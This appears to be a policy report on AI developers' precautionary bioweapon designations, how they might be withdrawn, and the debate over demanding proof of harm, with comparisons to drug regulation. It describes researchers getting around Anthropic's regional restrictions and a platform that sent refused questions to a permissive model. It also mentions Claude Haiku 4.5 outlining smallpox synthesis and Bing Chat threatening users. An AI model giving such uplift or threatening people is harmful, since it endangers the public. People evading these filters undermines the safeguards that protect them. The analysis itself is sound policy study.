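The same report disclosed an embarrassing failure in Anthropic's safeguards. Over eleven months, the company ran 133 million contractor conversations without its bioweapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors were a limited group, and the gap does not show that anybody misused a model. The public learned of the failure because Anthropic reported it. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not ask for an outside review of the report.

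For known weapons, Anthropic has continued to apply its precautionary rule. In September 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold. It used the same wording for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic went further only for Mythos 5.1, judging that the model "has" the capability. As with Opus 4, the filters apply in either case, so the company has no pressing reason to prove that a model has the capability.

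For novel weapons, it judged that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". In a published independent review, MCNAIR found that this decision depended mostly on sessions in which experts and non-experts probed the model. In those sessions, the model failed to provide good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and technical advice with the right degree of confidence. The newest automated test for this threshold dated from May. MCNAIR wanted third parties to check such findings, because they rest largely on subjective evidence.

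In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The evidence on Mythos 5.1 suggests why they might not. If poor judgment is mainly what keeps a model below the threshold, better judgment alone could carry the next model over it, and Anthropic would find out only when experts tested that model. The public version, Fable 5.2, would still have its biology filters, so the immediate danger would come from anyone who got past them, stole the weights or misused the Mythos access that Anthropic gives to approved organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

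## Whether a precautionary designation can be withdrawn

A precautionary designation is based on doubt, so better evidence should be able to end it. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it would keep testing the model and "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

No developer is known to have withdrawn a precautionary designation from a named model. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, whose later policies and model reports show no sign of a withdrawal. OpenAI or Google could have relaxed its treatment of an older model without announcing it.

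Besides finding new evidence about the same model, a developer can give a smaller or later model a lower designation, redefine the threshold, or keep the designation and lighten the safeguards. Anthropic has done all three without having to show that a model it had restricted was harmless.

### What the frameworks say about withdrawal

Anthropic's statement set no date, named no test, and said only what the company "may" do if a finding favoured the model. Its condition was also weaker than the one in the company's policy, which allowed ASL-2 only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model just below a threshold would not have qualified. The policy required a follow-up assessment of any model that moved up to ASL-3 to confirm that it did not need more safeguards, but it did not require anyone to check whether the model needed fewer.

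The current policy, version 3.4, has no withdrawal procedure either. It commits Anthropic to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that can significantly help people make known weapons. The commitment wouldn't cover a model that lacked this ability, but the policy doesn't describe how Anthropic would establish that a model it already treats as having the ability actually lacks it.

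OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar gap. It requires the company to review its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are not working, but not if they may be unnecessary. OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This provision depends on a competitor's release rather than new evidence about OpenAI's own model, which would still count as High. In September 2026, OpenAI came closer to saying what evidence could justify withdrawing a designation when it wrote that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion about GPT-6 Astra.

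Google's alert thresholds suit a temporary precaution better, because the closer assessment they prompt could find that the model is below the critical level. Google would then have grounds to lift the extra protections, but it is not known to have done so for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

### A lower designation for a smaller model

By October 2025, Anthropic had released two more models under ASL-3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then released Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, faster model, under ASL-2. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran automated rule-out tests in biology and autonomy and found the model "well below" the ASL-3 thresholds. It performed similarly to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had cleared in May.

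Haiku 4.5 shows that one precautionary designation did not commit Anthropic to restricting every later release. But there was less evidence for clearing Haiku 4.5 than for Sonnet 4, which was cleared largely on the basis of a trial with human participants and three days of expert probing. Sonnet 4 had also scored above the rule-out cutoff on both long virology tasks, so if Haiku 4.5 performed like Sonnet 4, "well below" was too strong a description.

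At ASL-2, Anthropic relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less strict than its predecessor, Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked how to synthesise the smallpox virus, Haiku 4.5 gave extensive warnings and then a theoretical outline, whereas Haiku 3.5 had refused. Anthropic judged the outline not nearly detailed enough to be harmful, and said it was working on more consistent refusals.

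Clearing Haiku 4.5 did not reduce the doubt about Opus 4, and fewer new models are likely to be cleared in the same way. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons, although it describes the model as a faster, lower-cost complement to its larger one.

### Redefining the threshold

Anthropic first removed a threshold in October 2024. Its original policy had required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and adapt without human help. The company had adopted this threshold partly as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats. It later decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted more tests and preparation.

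Every Claude model was then at the baseline level, so the change lifted no restrictions on them. It may later have helped keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, even though one of Anthropic's two tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the checkpoint.

The 2026 change to the threshold for novel weapons was more complicated. The table compares the wording Anthropic adopted in February with the version in force since May 26.

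| Part of the definition | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds |
| Potential damage | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

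Under the new wording, the model has to be more capable, but the weapon can be less destructive. Mowshowitz worries that it covers only models that can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. But it does cover a case the old definition did not, a model that could replace a top specialist in making a weapon about as bad as COVID-19. It no longer covers a model that could give an expert team significant help with something far worse but could not replace a specialist.

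Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released soon after the change, is the model most likely to have stayed below the threshold because of the new wording. Anthropic thought the model could give well-resourced attackers the kind of help the old wording described, but it didn't specify how destructive the weapons would be, so its statement doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic's plan for a model that crossed it was to extend protections to more uses and advise policymakers. The company blocked almost all biology questions on the public version anyway, so the new wording probably affected what Anthropic said about the model more than what users could do with it.

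Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research twice. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In July, it ruled out cases where progress was steady but would have been much slower without AI. The pace must now also be double the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

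These revisions do not seem to have changed any model's status. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On that estimate, no model would have crossed the threshold even under the broader reading that Anthropic rejected in July. Models can also reach the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, but they were still some way from doing so. Mowshowitz reports that the best internal model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's past work, while the company thought a full replacement would score about 85 per cent.

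The February rewrite came closer to changing a model's status, because it dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after Anthropic had repeated that it was becoming hard to rule out that capability. Nobody had settled whether Claude Opus 4.6 had the capability, but no threshold depended on the answer any longer.

Redefining a threshold can therefore have the same effect as withdrawing a designation, but before a model is ever restricted. Changing Anthropic's policy takes more formal approval than deciding about a single model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must also publish the new policy and a record of the differences by the day the policy takes effect. Outsiders can then see that a threshold has moved, but Anthropic doesn't have to show which models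 would have crossed the old one.

### Lighter safeguards on Claude Fable 5

A developer can relax a restriction while still treating the model as dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5. At launch, Anthropic described the model's safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false positives later. A classifier checked each request, and those it flagged as restricted biology went to a less capable model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the excessive blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

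On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reduced these biology "fallbacks" by about 85 per cent in its own testing. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work.

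Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. A separate programme gives verified life scientists more permissive access to some of Anthropic's other models.

Anthropic blocked less because the new classifier was better at separating harmless questions from dangerous ones, not because it had evidence that Fable 5 was less dangerous than it had thought. In the same announcement, it wrote that its tests showed the model could give a malicious user significant uplift.

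The evidence that the new classifier protected people as well as the old one was thin. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how often either version missed such requests. The 85 per cent reduction in blocked requests doesn't show whether the new classifier missed more of them. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 1,500, including all ten, a reduction of 85 per cent. If the new classifier missed five of the ten, it would block 1,495, and the reduction would be 85.05 per cent. SecureBio's later tests of Claude Opus 5.5 were more informative because they measured refusals of both restricted and harmless questions, before and after a similar change.

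Starting with a broad filter was still a sensible way to release the model. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Proving that the model was safe would probably have been impossible, but the company could narrow the filter without that proof.

### Why designations tend to stick

Developers often replace a model before a study could clear it. For Opus 4, a trial with a good chance of excluding an uplift of 2.8 might have needed about 260 people in each group. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 before such a trial could plausibly have finished, so it would have paid for a large study to clear a model it had already replaced.

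Newer models also tend to get the same safeguards as older ones. In July 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8 after judging that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5. In September, it released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Comparing a new model with an earlier one is a reasonable way to choose safeguards quickly, but it can't show whether the earlier model needed them.

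Fixed baselines make withdrawal even harder. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the AI models available in 2023. A model therefore can't drop below a threshold just because everyone now has access to something equally good. Fixed baselines are sensible because otherwise each company could use its rivals' releases to excuse its own. But they also mean that a model's measured uplift will rarely fall over time, and better prompting and tools may increase it.

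None of the frameworks makes anyone responsible for checking whether a precaution is still necessary. The listed duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer include approving releases and handling reports of violations, but not reconsidering old designations. The company's regular risk reports would be a natural place to reconsider them, because they already have to cover which thresholds its models have crossed.

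Anyone who reopened a case would have little to gain. If a manager removed a model's filters and somebody then misused it, people would blame the manager. If the filters stayed, some users would complain, but the developer could often satisfy them by making the filters more precise, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Mowshowitz noted that when Anthropic revisited an old judgment in August 2026, it became more cautious, raising its rating of February's risk from "very low" to "low".

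A designation that never ends does little harm if the safeguards are narrow and impose little burden, as they were for Opus 4. It matters much more when a precaution keeps scientists from using a model or stops a developer from training the next one.

### Review dates and exit evidence

A developer that restricts a model could make withdrawal more realistic by announcing at the start when it will review the restriction and what evidence would lead it to lift it. Anthropic, for example, could have said that it would review Opus 4 within a year and return it to ASL-2 if a large trial put the upper limit on uplift below 2.8 and experts found no other serious route to harm. That would have given the company a reason to pay for the trial and shown the public how the precaution could end. Public authorities have lifted precautions before, as the US did for saccharin, and the EU AI Act allows developers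 to request reassessment.

Being able to withdraw a designation can also make people more willing to accept strict rules. Mowshowitz argues that making a rule strict is too risky if nobody can ever loosen it.

The review must also have a default outcome. If the restriction expires unless somebody renews it, the burden of proof moves to those who want to keep it, and a developer can escape the restriction by not running the study. If the restriction continues until the developer produces the evidence, the burden stays with the developer.

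The main argument against making a designation easy to withdraw is that companies would be under constant pressure to get it withdrawn. A developer could repeat its trial until one cleared the model. If the true uplift were exactly at the margin, each trial would have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing the model, and ten independent trials would have a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once. To prevent this, the developer would need to register its trials in advance and count all of them, including those that failed to clear the model.

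Pressure can also affect the thresholds themselves. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold, or find another way around it, when a model crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a release is pending. He also thinks companies should sometimes accept the drawbacks of keeping a rule they now consider mistaken.

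These objections are stronger against a vague exit condition than a specific one. Anthropic's 2025 statement let the company remove the protections whenever it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so commercial pressure could have influenced the conclusion. A test fixed in advance reduces that risk, particularly if an outside body checks the result. A company that keeps control of a model's weights can also restore the filters if new evidence shows that removing them was a mistake, although it can't undo any harm done in the meantime.

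## The demand for proof of real-world harm

Many critics of precaution want developers and governments to restrict a model only when it has caused harm, or when somebody has demonstrated that it adds risk beyond that of the tools people already have. There would then be no precautionary designations to withdraw. The critics argue that a restriction is sure to have drawbacks, while the harm it guards against may never happen. Much of what a model could tell an attacker is already in libraries and on the internet. And since anyone can describe some route from a new technology to a disaster, almost anything could be restricted if such descriptions counted as proof.

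Politicians used this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* as examples of a movement that they think may ask for too much evidence.

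### What counts as proof

People who demand proof can mean at least three things. The strictest demand is for actual harm, so a restriction must wait until the model has hurt somebody. A more moderate demand is for a measurement of marginal risk, meaning a study showing that the model makes some harm more likely than existing tools do. The US Supreme Court made a similar demand of the workplace safety regulator in the 1980 benzene case. The mildest demand is for a plausible mechanism and some evidence for it, such as a credible plan of attack and test results showing that the model could help with part of it.

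Lofgren's letter comes closest to demanding proof of actual harm. Newsom did not go that far, since he also said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", as the AI publication Transformer reported. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked that marginal risk be understood before governments depart from existing rules.

Seventeen researchers took a more flexible position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wanted a "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal" policies, which allows a lower standard when a policy commits a government to less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harms. A developer's test results would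 therefore count even if nobody had yet misused the model.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to assess the marginal risk of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers first name the threat and the likely attackers. They then establish how much risk there would be without open models and how well society already defends against it. Next, they look for evidence that open models add to the risk, and ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. Finally, they state their assumptions and uncertainties.

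Six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left out or only partly completed some of these steps. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the studies were not enough to show an increased risk, but did not conclude that they were wrong.

They worked through two examples. They found that the marginal risk from sexual images made of people without their consent was considerable. Image-editing software had existed for decades, but open models made it much easier for non-experts to produce such images of a particular person, and there were already victims. They found that the marginal risk from tools that search software for flaws was low, because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models.

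The 2024 finding about software assumed that defenders would keep better access to the tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unreported flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The 2024 finding may still have been right about the models of that year, but a finding of low marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

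For biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to dangerous information. But a small study can miss a real increase. Anyone who demands measured marginal risk and accepts "not significant" as an answer therefore presumes that a model is safe until harm is shown.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, applied the same idea when considering whether to restrict open weights. Its *Open Model Weights Report* (2024) found the existing evidence insufficient. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later.

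NTIA also identified a difficulty with waiting for evidence. It noted in its *Background* chapter that most research concerns models that are already public, so evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after release. A restriction imposed then would come too late for open weights.

### The baseline problem

Marginal risk depends on what researchers compare a model with. NTIA counted only the risks that future open models would add to those from models already released, so the baseline rises with every release.

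Suppose 10 per cent of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2023, and each new model raises their success rate by 15 per cent of its previous value. A regulator restricts any model that at least doubles the rate.

| Model | Novices who succeed | Compared with the previous model or tools | Compared with the tools of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.5% | 1.15 times | 1.15 times |
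| Second | 13.2% | 1.15 times | 1.32 times |
| Third | 15.2% | 1.15 times | 1.52 times |
| Fourth | 17.5% | 1.15 times | 1.75 times |
| Fifth | 20.1% | 1.15 times | 2.01 times |

The regulator would restrict the fifth model if it used the tools of 2023 as a fixed baseline, but it would never restrict any model if the baseline drifted. By the tenth model, novices would succeed four times as often as in 2023, although no single release had raised the rate by more than 15 per cent. Better tests would not help, because the regulator in this example already measures every improvement exactly. Anthropic's "frog-boiling" worry was a different one, that testers might overlook small improvements.

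Competition makes the baseline drift faster, because each company's release becomes part of the baseline for its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this by fixing their baselines at 2023 and 2021, respectively.

A fixed baseline does not measure how much harm restricting one particular model would prevent. If an equally capable model is already available without filters, adding them to another prevents little harm, which matters under a cost-based decision rule. A single company has to take its rivals' models as given, and Anthropic's 2025 policy let it lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. A regulator whose rules cover every company can change what the rivals release, so it has less excuse for using a baseline that shifts as new models come out. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute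 an unsafe open model.

Fixed baselines are also awkward to use in trials. A control group in 2026 would need to use search engines as they were in 2023, without the AI answers that many now include. Testers could reuse scores from an old control group, but only if the new participants had similar skills and attempted the same tasks.

### Where Narayanan and Kapoor stand

The best-known case against restricting AI on speculative grounds is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight Institute in 2025. They objected to basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have no comparable record and no precise model, so their estimates are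 personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

They also argued that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a stronger objection to licences and bans than to a company's decision to filter its own product. Someone could accept it and still approve of Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4, which no government had imposed.

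In May 2026, the two restated their position in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology. He thought it was not, and that this could justify governments stopping companies from selling dangerous products.

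Narayanan and Kapoor replied that precaution can be warranted before any actual harm occurs, but that it needs a stronger justification, especially when a less restrictive measure would work. It must be stronger still if a measure burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, such as toolmakers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They considered voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure and accepted that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

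Their main objection was that restrictions would not work for long. Open models were only months behind the best closed ones, so keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading would require ever tighter control over research and publication. They preferred building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For biological attacks, this would include screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences.

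These measures work against attackers whatever model they use, and even if they use none. But Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that governments had done little to implement them. A developer deciding whether to release a model this month cannot rely on defences that nobody has built, and adding filters to the model does not prevent anyone from building those defences.

### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof directs attention to harms that are easy to study and benefits companies that control the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what went wrong. Companies also have reason not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

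The tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. Casper and colleagues see a similar risk in AI, and point out that five of the 2024 proposal's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The proposal's authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations.

This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more proof, but it doesn't show that the demand is always unreasonable. The parallel with tobacco is also loose. Tobacco companies were disputing evidence about illnesses that people already had, while the biological danger from AI is still a forecast, and some of the loudest warnings about it come from AI companies.

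Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They concede that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list fifteen goals for process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the EU had fully met nine of these goals in February 2025, while the US and the UK had each met only one, by setting up a government AI institute.

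The two camps nearly agree on this point, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to require reports on how people use AI and how it fails. But requiring reports doesn't settle how to treat a model while the evidence is inconclusive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and acting too late, which arises because AI advances faster than the evidence about its risks. The dilemma is worst when a measure is both expensive and hard to reverse. A developer can add a narrow filter before the evidence is available and remove it later, but a ban on open models would be a much larger gamble.

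In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published a month before it restricted ChatGPT agent, OpenAI rejected the strictest demand for proof. It did not think it was "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. It also admitted that its assessments relied on assumptions about weapon-making that were hard to test. Together, these statements support acting on a plausible mechanism for harm, but neither sets a threshold for how plausible it must be.

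### Rare disasters and frequent smaller harms

Waiting for actual harm makes more sense when the harm is frequent, visible and limited. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, the company used over 4,700 fake personas to talk with at least 25,000 people. The victims were harmed, but investigators could find and measure the harm and shut the accounts down. To block every request that could conceivably help a fraudster, Anthropic would have had to refuse a great deal of ordinary writing.

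Frequent harms can also stay hidden. A person whom a biased AI system turns down for a job usually can't tell why, and developers find it easier to remove openly hostile statements from a model than subtler associations. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination, but the absence of complaints about such harms is weak evidence that they are rare unless someone has looked for them.

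Demanding proof of actual harm does not work for rare disasters, because the first evidence could be the event that the restriction should have prevented. The absence of earlier disasters proves very little. If attacks occurred at a steady average rate, two years without one would still be compatible with a rate of 1.5 a year, by the same rule of three that applies to failed test attempts. Showing that the rate was below one in 20 years would take about 60 years without an attack, and models change too quickly for the rate to stay steady that long. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a 28 per cent chance of disaster on each launch.

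Researchers can measure marginal risk fairly well for frequent harms, because they can compare the amount of fraud or abusive images before and after a new tool appears. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a biological attack, so researchers test whether a model helps novices with harmless substitute tasks. The largest laboratory trial so far could not rule out that the model doubled novices' success rate. A regulator that required a positive finding would have had no grounds to act on that result, even if the true effect was large.

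Of the three kinds of proof, only a plausible mechanism can reliably be available before a rare disaster, but people have also used it to justify bad policies. In the 1990s, American officials tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Criminals could indeed do this, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that encryption made online banking and shopping possible after court rulings and executive action rolled back the restrictions. A plausible mechanism is therefore enough to justify a safeguard against a catastrophe if the safeguard imposes little burden, but a more burdensome one needs evidence about how likely the harm is and whether the safeguard would prevent it.

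### Five biology cases from 2026

If proof of harm is not to require a completed attack, it must come from earlier signs, such as attempts at misuse. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor complained of a "striking dearth" of knowledge about how attackers use AI. Anthropic supplied some in September 2026 by describing five cases of biological research that it considered potentially dangerous. It believed no company had published such evidence before.

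| Research | Response of the filters | Claude's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off stronger models | Mostly clerical help with analysis and study design |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block it | A complete draft grant application in about an hour |
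| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Largely did not block it | A catalogue of toxins and a system for optimising them |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Largely did not block it | Design work and deliberately vague progress reports |

All five cases involved working scientists who had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. The same work could lead to vaccines, painkillers or weapons. Anthropic concluded that researchers linked to states of concern were evading its controls to do such work, but it did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm or that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

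The cases therefore do not prove actual harm. They also provide little evidence of marginal risk, because Anthropic did not compare what the researchers achieved with what they could have done using other tools. An expert who drafts a grant application in an hour saves time, but could probably have written it anyway.

The cases do make part of the mechanism more credible. Skilled people with access to laboratories want help from advanced models and will go to some trouble to get it. Several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to an American intelligence assessment that Anthropic cites. Nothing published connects the five researchers to such a programme, although the chikungunya work was due to take place at a military institute.

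The blocked requests are especially hard to interpret. In the chikungunya case, the scientists would have reached Claude through a platform that sent refused questions to a competitor's more permissive model. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May, the platform's operator returned within days, and the research continued. A sceptic could conclude that the filter achieved little, while someone who favours precaution could answer that it denied the researchers Claude's help with the most dangerous parts. Settling this would require knowing how much further they would have got if Claude had answered the blocked requests, which the filter prevented anyone from finding out.

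The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had decided in 2025 that neither model needed its stronger safeguards, and it estimated that they gave the researcher only limited help. This mildly supports that decision, but the threshold for those safeguards concerned novices, and this user was a specialist.

Outsiders cannot check these judgments because Anthropic did not name the institutions, countries or techniques, saying that identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. A wider search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Independent reviewers with access to the conversations could assess how much each user gained, and regular counts using the same method would show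 whether such attempts were becoming more common.

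## Who must prove safety in drug, chemical and environmental law

For almost a century, governments have had to decide whether companies must prove their products are safe or officials must prove they are dangerous. They have chosen differently for drugs, chemicals, workplaces and food.

| Rule | Who bears the burden | What they must show | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 to 1962 | Maker | Safety | Sale begins after 60 days unless the regulator objects |
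| US drugs since 1962 | Maker | Safety and effectiveness | No sale |
| US chemicals already in use | Government | Unreasonable risk | Sale continues |
| New US chemicals since 2016 | Maker, in effect | Unreasonable risk is unlikely | No manufacture, or manufacture under restrictions |
| EU chemicals | Maker for the data, government for most restrictions | Properties and safe use, then unacceptable risk | No sale before registration, sale afterwards |
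| US workplace exposure | Government | Significant risk | The old limit stays |
| EU food | Government | Possible harm | A provisional restriction can apply |

### Drugs

In 1937, an untested American medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required makers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The maker bore the burden of proof, but the default still favoured sale, because the maker could sell the drug if the FDA did not intervene within 60 days of the application.

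Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the German sedative thalidomide because the company had supplied too little clinical evidence. Doctors abroad later linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. But some Americans took it even though it was never approved for sale. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors under a research exemption. The doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. The FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the US.

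In 1962, Congress required makers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies, and to get the FDA's permission before testing it on people. A drug could no longer be approved simply because the FDA had not objected. The FDA also reviewed the drugs that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone and found about a third of them ineffective, according to its *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

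The new burden was heavy. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

### Peltzman's estimate and the replies

Companies introduced 233 drugs with new active ingredients in the five years before the 1962 law and 93 in the five years after it. In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman modeled new drugs as a delayed response to growing demand for medicines. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law. He attributed the whole shortfall from that prediction to the law.

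Peltzman estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer useless drugs. He estimated that they lost $300 million to $400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. By these figures, the law cost consumers a net $250 million to $350 million a year.

At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the decline had started before 1962 and that truly important drugs were still appearing at the old rate. It also said that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman observed that the second claim came close to a tautology, because the FDA itself decided when a drug was known to be safe and effective. The claim therefore couldn't show that the FDA's standard of proof was right.

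The FDA found it harder to dismiss William Wardell, a pharmacologist who compared the drugs available in the US and Britain and concluded that Britain had gained more from getting drugs sooner than it had lost through side effects. The FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one suspicious official could block them. It improved its procedures, and the head of its drug bureau later withdrew the claim that the US was not lagging behind. Some of the harm from delay therefore came from how officials applied the burden of proof, and the FDA could reduce that harm without changing the law.

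The main statistical objection was that Peltzman had ignored other reasons for the decline. Researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, and the thalidomide disaster would have made companies and doctors more careful whatever Congress did. To separate these causes, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the US with Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain.

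They estimated that the American rules had raised the cost of each new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase. They had only two years of British data from before 1962, so their baseline is uncertain, but they chose assumptions that tend to understate the effect of regulation. This is good evidence that the law had a large cost, though smaller than Peltzman thought.

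Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is also open to question. The expert ratings he used suggested that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective, well below the third that the FDA found, though the two figures cover different groups of drugs because Peltzman looked only at new active ingredients. He also inferred waste from what doctors bought. If doctors kept prescribing a useless drug because they never discovered it didn't work, his method would have counted it as valuable.

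*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) later added another harm of keeping drugs off the market. It argues that an analysis of FDA rules is incomplete unless it counts the unsafe or ineffective treatments that people use outside the agency's control while they wait. Restricting one AI model has a similar effect when users can switch to an unfiltered one.

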